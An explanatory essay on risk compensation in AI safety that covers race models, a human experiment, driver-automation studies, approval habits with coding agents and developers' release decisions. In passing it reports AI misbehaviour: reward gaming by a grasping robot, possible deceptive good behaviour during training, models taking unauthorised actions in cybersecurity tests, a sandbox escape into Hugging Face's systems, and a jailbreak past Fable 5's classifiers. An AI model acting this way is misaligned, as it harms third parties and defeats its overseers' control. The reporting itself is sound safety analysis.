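The less cautious companies soon reach the limit, and after that every safety gain lowers the risk. The more cautious ones have more room to increase performance, so an eightfold improvement in safety doesn't lower their risk. Modeling Cooperation also concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not very concerned about safety. The cautious companies in the table are still never more dangerous than the others. They benefit less from safety research because they have already avoided much of the risk it would have removed.

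Trammell's single developer also compensates more when it is holding back. But it adds capability because it values the capability itself, while these companies want it only to beat each other.

Trager and his coauthors found that a breakthrough can raise total risk in their model, but they consider this highly unlikely in practice. The breakthrough would have to work at every level of performance, and performance would have to determine the winner in a particular way. The simple version above meets the first condition, yet the safety benefit is only cancelled, leaving total risk unchanged.

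They also found cases in which safety research lowers the risk even though the companies are competing. In one, the technique works only for less powerful systems, so companies can't use it to justify higher performance. In another, only the leading company receives the safety gain. If the leader is already at the practical limit, helping the company behind it can also reduce risk.

The model leaves out the important possibility that safety research may also raise the practical limit on performance. Some risk compensation would then return, though Modeling Cooperation expects less of it than when companies are far below the limit.

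### Spending on safety

In the trade-off model, companies choose a point on a curve. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at how rivals buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. They use these two formulas:

performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

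*A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results grow with more computing power. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is the odds against a disaster, so a value of 5 means the developer avoids causing one five times out of six.

In a rough calculation with these formulas, a safety gain leads developers to spend less on safety, but the chance of a disaster still falls. Suppose two identical developers have a fixed amount of computing power, either can cause a disaster, and they lose only the prize if one happens. Let *α* = *β* = 0.5, *θ* = 0 and *A* = 10. Each developer then spends 25 percent of its computing power on safety, and the chance of a disaster is 31 percent. Doubling *A* would lower that chance to 17 percent if spending stayed the same. But each developer cuts its safety spending to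 about 18 percent, so the chance falls only to 20 percent. The compensation share is therefore about 21 percent, far below the full offset in the simple version of the trade-off model.

Jensen and colleagues study changes in the price of computing power. If it gets cheaper and developers use four times as much for both safety and performance, with *α* and *β* still at 0.5, performance doubles. Safety rises by about 41 percent if *θ* is 0.5, but falls by half if *θ* is 2. More generally, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Nobody knows the value of *θ* for future AI systems, but if powerful systems are much harder to make safe, cheaper chips could offset some of the benefit of safety research.

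In the model, a small subsidy to one developer may make disaster more likely, but a very large one makes disaster very unlikely because the favored developer gets so far ahead that nobody can catch it, and it can then spend freely on safety. The result for large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed, because a developer that also wanted performance for its own sake would still have a reason to take risks.

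Helping the more careful developer is not always best either, because its rival may cut corners to keep up, and in some cases this outweighs the benefit. This help is more reliable when the rival believes that safety is very easy and when only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better than a general change in prices. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computer for many chosen values but did not prove them in general.

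### The race or the harm to others

A developer may go too fast because it ignores harm to others, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan tried to separate these two causes in the model of three competing developers. In the main scenario, the developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts if they race, and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

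Removing the competition for the prize, while each developer still ignores most of the harm to the others, closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But the share due to competition depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the ignored harm. Averaged over both orders, competition explains 65 percent of the gap if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if that risk is 25 percent. Fixing only one cause could therefore leave much of the risk in place.

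Gan uses the model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the accord can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but developers still have a reason to race. Even requiring every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent would lower the risk only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4 percent.

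A developer that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. In the model, publishing all research immediately would help more, because no developer could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some of their findings secret.

### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

All of these models assume that developers take some account of the danger. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first published in December 2025, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when developers deploy. The paper considers two rivals that are both close to deploying a very powerful AI system. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. If the system is safe, the first developer gets most of its value and the other gets a share *S*. If it is unsafe, both lose *D*.

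Each rival compares going first with letting the other go first. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so it cancels out of the comparison. A rival deploys once the value of the system reaches

*I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*) × *π*)

where *π* is the chance that the system is safe. The table uses a cost of 10 and gives the loser no share of the prize:

| Chance of safe AI (*π*) | Loss from catastrophe (*D*) | Value at which rivals deploy | Value at which the first to deploy gains | Value at which both together gain |
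|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 2,020 |
| 80% | 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

In the first row, if the value is between 20 and 120, a rival will deploy even though it expects to lose, because it would lose more if the other deployed first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A catastrophe ten times as large makes the region much wider but doesn't delay deployment.

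Because of the same insensitivity, the rivals don't compensate for a safeguard that only reduces the damage from a catastrophe. If it cuts the damage from 1,000 to 100, they deploy at the same point as before, and society keeps the whole benefit. A safeguard that prevents catastrophes leads them to deploy sooner, because a safe system is more likely to deliver the prize. Raising the chance of safe AI from 50 to 80 percent lowers the deployment threshold from 20 to 12.5. If the system's value grows by 50 percent a year, the rivals deploy about 14 months sooner. The risk of catastrophe still falls from 50 to 20 percent, unless researchers would have used those 14 months to make the system safer.

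A developer has another reason to hurry if it has, or thinks it has, a safety gain that its rival lacks. Suppose it believes its system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45 percent chance. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, the developer's threshold for deploying falls from 20 to 10, because it now sees deploying first as a way to protect the world from the rival's system. In this case, a larger catastrophe would make it deploy even sooner.

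Tan's remedies are similar to those of Guest and colleagues. In the first row of the table, the two rivals would delay deployment until it brought them a combined gain if the loser received about 45 percent of the prize, or if a developer whose system caused a catastrophe faced an extra liability of 200. Tan suggests that developers deposit the money for this liability in advance, but accepts that none could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

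The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system whether or not the developer waits. If one developer's decision to wait could persuade the other to wait too, the size would matter again.

### When danger leads to restraint

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which two firms can stop development. If the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too. In that case, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm can see what the other is doing and how far it trusts the other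 to act sensibly.

In a second model, firms can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that AI is dangerous only when it gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

In this model, a safety gain can backfire. Suppose the firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. Suppose also that racing carries a constant risk of disaster. Racing together is more profitable if that risk is below 5 percent a year. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 6 to 4 percent could therefore lead two careful firms to race, raising their risk from zero to 4 percent a year. If the firms were already racing, the same safeguard would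 cut their risk by a third.

Faster safety research has the opposite effect on their incentives, because firms have less to gain by getting ahead of it. If it lets careful firms increase their profits by 8 percent a year instead of 5, racing is more profitable only when its risk is below 2 percent a year. But Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race, and that keeping pace is harder if firms can hide their latest systems from each other.

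Safety work that makes it less dangerous to get ahead of safety research therefore encourages firms to race, while work that speeds up the research makes it easier for them to hold back.

### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how pairs of people recruited online behave in a simple race. Each participant played a company developing a new technology and, in every round, chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half.

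Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

The danger was that a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each pair played with only one of these maximums. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards:

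| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner with the average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 51% |

The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and they found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later, and people in it chose Unsafe somewhat more often. How willing people were to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices in the race.

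These figures imply very little risk compensation. When the maximum risk falls from 60 to 10 percent, the setback risk in the table would fall from 33.5 to 5.6 percent if behavior stayed the same. It falls to 6.4 percent instead, a compensation share of about 3 percent. There is no sign of compensation when the maximum risk falls from 90 to 60 percent.

People responded much more to their rivals. In one of the researchers' analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which the paper's title emphasises. Being ahead made people less likely to choose Unsafe after both players had chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. The researchers had not planned to test either effect. In the type of analysis they had planned, the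 effect of the rival's last choice was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

The rules of the game explain part of this behavior. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who also chooses Unsafe for nine rounds earns an average of 61 units if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. A player who always chooses Safe against that rival earns 5.4. Copying an Unsafe rival is therefore better than always choosing Safe, even when it carries a 90 percent chance of losing everything. In a nine-round game against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win and adds at most a 10 percent risk of a setback.

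The experiment is a long way from a real AI race. The players were not AI developers, and they were competing for £2. A setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a danger they share with everyone else. Language models aren't an easy substitute for human players either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier models play the same game and found that their play varied less than people's.

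If developers behave like these players, safety research should lower risk by nearly as much as engineers expect, because people who don't respond to risk won't act less carefully when it falls. But they also wouldn't become more careful if it rose. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

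## When AI seems safer than it is

Most of the models of AI developers' behavior assume that each company knows how dangerous its system is. In practice, companies and users have to estimate the danger, and a safeguard can make a system look safer than it is. When a company deploys more because its system has become safer, the added deployment cancels part of the safety gain. If the company has overestimated that gain, it deploys even more, and no safety improvement offsets the risk from that extra deployment.

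### What an overestimate costs

In Trammell's single-developer model, a developer with *k* = 0 raises capability and deployment (*C*) to match its safety work (*S*), so its chance of survival, exp(−*C*/*S*), stays at 37 percent. If it thinks its safety work is twice as effective as it really is, it chooses *C* = 2*S*, and its chance of survival falls to exp(−2), or about 14 percent.

| Actual safety work | Safety work as the developer sees it | Capabilities chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival | Developer's expected utility |
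|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 26% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 14% | 0.27 |

When safety work really doubles, the developer deploys twice as much, survival is no less likely, and the developer's expected utility doubles. But if the developer wrongly believes that safety work has doubled, survival becomes much less likely and the developer does worse even by its own standards.

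In what is probably the most realistic case, the developer overestimates a real safety gain. If safety work rises by half and the developer thinks it has doubled, survival falls to 26 percent, although the technology has become safer. Correcting the mistake would bring survival back to 37 percent but raise the developer's expected utility only from 0.53 to 0.55. The developer therefore has little reason to pay for a careful check, even if the public would gain a lot from one.

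Developers can also underestimate their safety work. A developer that thinks its safety work is half as effective as it really is will choose *C* = *S*/2 and survive 61 percent of the time. If developers were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate by a factor of two, the average chance of survival would still be about 37 percent. Overestimates are a bigger problem when several developers have similar systems, because the most optimistic one is likely to release first.

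### Three routes to a false sense of security

Guest and colleagues describe three ways alignment work could cause overconfidence, both among the people who decide whether to deploy a system, such as company leaders and regulators, and in society more broadly.

A system can look more aligned than it is. Researchers trained a robot to grasp objects, with people judging its success on camera. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. A more capable system might deliberately behave well during training to get deployed, though Guest and colleagues considered this hypothetical in 2023. Decision-makers can also overestimate protection against misuse. In 2016, internet users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abusive messages, and the company took it down. A developer may also fix one danger and overlook a similar one, for example by stopping a model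 from giving advice on dangerous viruses but not on other pathogens.

People may also assume that methods that work on current systems will work on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which was openly misaligned. Microsoft could apparently have prevented much of this by training the chatbot on human feedback, but they suggest it may have been good for the world that it didn't. The failure drew attention to alignment without doing much harm, while a well-behaved chatbot might have reassured people about future systems that the same training could not control. They may be right, but nobody can observe how complacent people would have become if the chatbot had behaved well.

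Safety methods can also fail to carry over from one language to another. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten AI agents and varied how many had instructions to behave in an aligned way. In English, having more of these agents lowered the group's score on an index of harmful collective behavior. In Japanese it raised the score, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". The English benefit appeared in all three model families Fukui tried, but the Japanese result depended on the model.

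Fukui compares this to Wilde's risk homeostasis, but no person in the simulations chooses a level of risk. The instructions themselves changed what the models wrote. The results are a reason to test safety methods in every language people will use them in, but they aren't evidence of risk compensation.

The remaining route is safety-washing, in which a developer does work that makes it look careful instead of work that reduces risk, much as companies "greenwash" by exaggerating their care for the environment. The developer may want to improve its reputation or avoid regulation and boycotts. Safety-washing is hard to detect because many techniques make a system both safer and more useful, so a company can present ordinary product development as safety work. Outsiders then find it harder to tell which work deserves their support.

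### Checking the claims

Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to assess high-risk systems because these auditors have less to gain from finding a system safe. An audit should look for problems that are hard to detect, since good behavior in ordinary tests is weak evidence about a system that might be hiding its aims. The calculation above also supports using outsiders, because a developer can make a large mistake about survival and lose little by it. But an auditor whose income depends on the developer may not be much more independent than the developer's own staff.

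Researchers should state which hazards a method addresses and whether they expect it to work on more capable models, to prevent misplaced confidence about future systems. Independent experts could assess companies' claims about safety research and publish the results. Guest and colleagues add that these experts should be willing to praise useful work even when it comes from a company whose general conduct worries them. Otherwise companies would have less reason to do such work.

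Developers should also be able to correct a bad decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it when new evidence appears, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the model. That control helps with harms that build up slowly enough for someone to notice, but it would not help in Trammell's model, where any catastrophe happens as soon as the developer deploys.

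### Drivers who stop watching the road

Users can also overestimate safety, and their behavior is much easier to study than a company's decision to release a model. But people may check a system less for several reasons. They may be compensating for the protection. They may pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it (habituation), even if the danger hasn't changed. Or they may trust a better product because it makes fewer mistakes, which is sensible if the extra trust matches the improvement.

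Cars with partial automation show how difficult these are to separate. The system steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent Volvos with a system called Pilot Assist to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. Cameras in the cars recorded when drivers used a phone, ate, groomed themselves or did something else that took their hands and eyes away from driving. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of highway driving time that each group spent on these activities:

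| Group | Weeks 1–2, no automation | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, no automation | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction with it more than tripled in the second half of the month. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist throughout. Before the trial, researchers had told groups A and B mostly about the system's limits, but had emphasised its benefits to group C. That may have made group C overconfident, but these drivers also drove more on highways and had newer software, so the training may not be the cause.

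The increase in groups A and B is based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about an hour, and those in group B for a combined total of about 36 minutes. The increase in overall distraction was statistically significant only in group B.

Drivers also chose when to turn the system on. Someone who switches on Pilot Assist to answer a message is compensating directly, but might otherwise have answered it without the car's help. The growth in distraction over the month looks more like increasing trust, and the study can't show whether that trust was justified.

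### Learning to satisfy the safeguard

Carmakers use reminders to keep drivers attentive, but drivers can learn to satisfy a reminder without paying attention. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a test of this by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then sounded louder and more urgent alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

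Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so a warning did not prove inattention. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per mile rose by 26 percent, while the number that escalated to stronger alarms fell by 64 percent as drivers learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also looked away from the road and did other things more often around the time of an alert.

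This behavior is closer to compensation than to habituation in the usual sense. Drivers responded to the reminders faster as the month went on, and some used this new skill to stay distracted. A carmaker that counted only escalated alarms would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. However, the sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Different steering controls might help. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of car owners. Those whose cars let them make small steering adjustments without switching off the automation were 40 to 48 percent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. But these answers are self-reported, and drivers who like to steer may prefer such cars in the first place.

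### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Distraction would matter less if the automation prevented enough crashes to offset it. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared crash rates per mile for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment, using police reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She focused on highways, where drivers use partial automation most, and on the types of crash it could prevent.

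The Nissan results look encouraging at first. Cars with forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than cars with no crash-avoidance features. The reduction was 54 percent for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and 62 percent for cars with the partial automation system. Going from 54 to 62 percent cuts the remaining crashes by about 17 percent.

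But Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have the system on, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of it. IIHS (2024) suggests headlights as one explanation, because the Nissans with partial automation were more likely to have good ones and the difference in crash rates was largest in the dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to how often cars left their lane.

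Cicchino concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature and that there is no good evidence it prevents crashes. Her results don't show that it causes them either. The automation might prevent some crashes while distraction causes a similar number, or both effects might be small. The data don't record whether the system was on during a crash. Nobody can calculate a compensation share without a reliable estimate of how many crashes the system would prevent if drivers stayed alert, and no such estimate exists.

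Still, buyers who think of partial automation as a safety feature probably overestimate it. Cicchino cites several studies in which the public, and even owners, thought such systems could do more than they can. Emergency braking has a much better record, and it leaves drivers little opportunity to compensate because it acts only when a crash is close. Driverless cars don't depend on a driver's attention, and in July 2026 IIHS reported that Waymo's had crash rates 68 percent lower than human drivers'.

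### Letting coding agents work alone

People who use AI coding agents face a similar choice about how closely to watch them. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer, and a bad command can delete files or publish private data. By default, users of early versions had to approve each action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By around 750 sessions, users did this over 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's request and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for new users.

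Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving an agent's every action to intervening when something goes wrong. Their reasons for interrupting partly support this. In a large sample of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections in 32 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. But an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted something important.

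Much of the change could reflect trust in a better product. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times staff intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Some of the change may also arise because people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Anthropic didn't measure whether experienced users suffered more harm, so we can't tell from the figures how much of a safety gain they offset.

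### When approval becomes a habit

Human approval can create a false sense of security. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

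Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. They refused about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is the clearest evidence of habituation among these studies, because the commands were just as dangerous late in a session as early on. But habituation explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own projects.

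A company that relied on human approval to catch 90 percent of dangerous commands would expect 10 out of 100 to get through, but at the testers' rate, 86 would get through.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses an automated check to block risky actions and allows the rest. It blocked 89 percent of the same commands and didn't get worse during long sessions. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

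If the testers are typical, auto mode cuts the share of dangerous commands that get through from 86 to 11 percent. People would have to run nearly eight times as many commands to cancel that gain. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more code changes. If the number of dangerous commands grew by the same proportion, the compensation share would be about 4 percent.

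That estimate is rough. Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, because productive users may have been more likely to choose it. The estimate also leaves out any move to riskier work. Auto mode lets the agent run for hours, and a user who thinks the check catches everything might give it access to more important systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its product is safe, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

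How auto mode compares with manual approval also depends on how people worked before. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks switched off, and auto mode adds protection to those, but it could reduce protection for a user who used to read every command.

### Warnings, labels and refusals

Designers have proposed many ways to stop people from relying too much on AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests statements about a model's limits, disclaimers and an extra click before an important decision. It also suggests removing features that make a chatbot seem human, such as a typing indicator. But people stop reading confirmation prompts if they see them too often, as Claude Code's permission requests show. Users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's proposed plans, compared with 3 percent of its permission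 requests. People may pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones, although they may also reject a plan because they want something different.

Warnings can make people more aware of risks without changing their behavior. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool for two weeks. After each answer, a second AI model checked the conversation for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and invented facts, and the tool displayed any that it found. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to a noticeable change in behavior. The study measured awareness and use of a warning tool, so it provides little evidence about risk compensation. The tool also displayed a message when it found no problems, which could create a false sense of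 security if people take the message as proof that an answer is correct.

Guardrails that block dangerous requests affect how people feel about a chatbot. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine a harmless or malicious reason for a request and then rate the chatbot's reply. People liked full answers best, whatever the reason. Among the refusals, they preferred a vague reply that gave general information without revealing that the chatbot was withholding anything. This reply cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

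Zheng and colleagues measured satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, not whether people relied on it more or took greater risks. A guardrail that people like could still lead them to use the chatbot more. A hidden refusal may also be harder to get around, because a malicious user might not realise that the chatbot has refused. But someone with a harmless question could also miss the refusal and mistake a deliberately incomplete answer for a full one.

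## What developers have released as safeguards improved

The developer of a coding agent decides whether to sell it before any user decides how closely to watch it. Casper expects companies to release more as their systems become safer. In 2024, Trammell agreed that developers were holding back very little, so a safety gain could do little to change what they released. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld models for safety reasons and later released similar ones with better safeguards.

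Casper's argument predicts this sequence, but the same sequence would occur if the companies were going to release such models anyway and the safeguards only made the releases less dangerous. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the companies would have done without the safeguards, which is much harder to find out than what they did.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Trammell's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback. In January 2022, OpenAI made models trained this way the default for developers who paid to use its systems. On November 30, it released ChatGPT, trained with the same method, to the public for free.

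OpenAI had withheld little before this. Developers had been using GPT-3, an earlier model without this training, since 2020, and most could sign up without a waiting list from November 2021. Human feedback also made the models better products, which probably explains a lot of ChatGPT's growth. If Guest and colleagues are right that Microsoft's Bing chatbot lacked this training, a large company was willing to release a chatbot without it a few months later.

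The method has also caused problems. People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings can encourage flattery, as in the 2025 version of ChatGPT that Casper criticised. That harm doesn't show how much the method changed OpenAI's release plans.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes learning about safety from "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in steps and studying what happens. A developer that works this way treats each release as part of its safety work, so it has a reason to release systems before its safeguards are perfect.

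### Rules that make safeguards a condition of release

As models became more capable, companies wrote down conditions for releasing them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying models with a "High" level of dangerous capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

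Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a release needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relies partly on legal thresholds, but it kept the older framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

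Under a rule like this, safeguards are worth a lot to the developer, because it can't sell a model it isn't allowed to release. The rule resembles a risk ceiling, but it sets no number, and the company decides what "sufficiently" means. The condition also applies to each model separately and doesn't limit how many people use a model or how many models a company releases, so total risk could rise even if every model meets the condition.

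Suppose a company will release a model once its safeguards stop 95 percent of attacks. It expects to need four months to reach that point, but a research advance gets it there in one. The company uses the whole advance to release earlier, so the public has the model for 11 months of the first year instead of 8, with the same risk per use. If use is steady, expected harm that year rises by about 38 percent. But if the company would otherwise have released the model after two months with weak safeguards, the same advance could prevent a great deal of harm.

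### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Models of this class are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so they are useful to criminals as well as defenders. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

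On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a newer model about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat more so. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious enough to catch some harmless requests too, but in its early data, fewer than 5 percent of sessions switched to the weaker model. The Glasswing partners got the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

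Anthropic also paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets the model to give a whole class of dangerous answers. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released the model because it had built the safeguards, which is close to the behavior that Casper describes, but it had also built them because it wanted to release the model.

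Developers will probably continue to respond this way as the classifiers improve. Anthropic plans to narrow the blocks on biology and chemistry as soon as it can, because many of the blocked requests come from legitimate researchers. A more accurate classifier could let through fewer dangerous requests, or the same number while blocking far fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's plan suggests that it will use at least part of any gain in accuracy to allow wider use.

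### The suspension in June

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The company couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

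Public access went from nothing to worldwide soon after the fix, which suggests that the safeguard led to the release. But the government might have lifted the controls without the new classifier, based only on Anthropic's finding that the bypass was less dangerous than it might have seemed. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration.

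The bypass was a test result, and Anthropic judged that it exposed only routine defensive work. More worrying incidents happened while companies and governments were testing models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Most involved Mythos 5, and they included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Keeping a model from the public therefore doesn't remove all of its risk, and an estimate of total risk that counts only public use would miss the risk from testing.

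### GPT-6 Astra and the cancelled GPT-6.1

OpenAI slowed its training after an accident of this kind. In an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models, running with reduced safeguards, broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy, a longer hold on its largest planned training run, and "great cost and delays" to research from the stricter security. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had moved resources towards safety.

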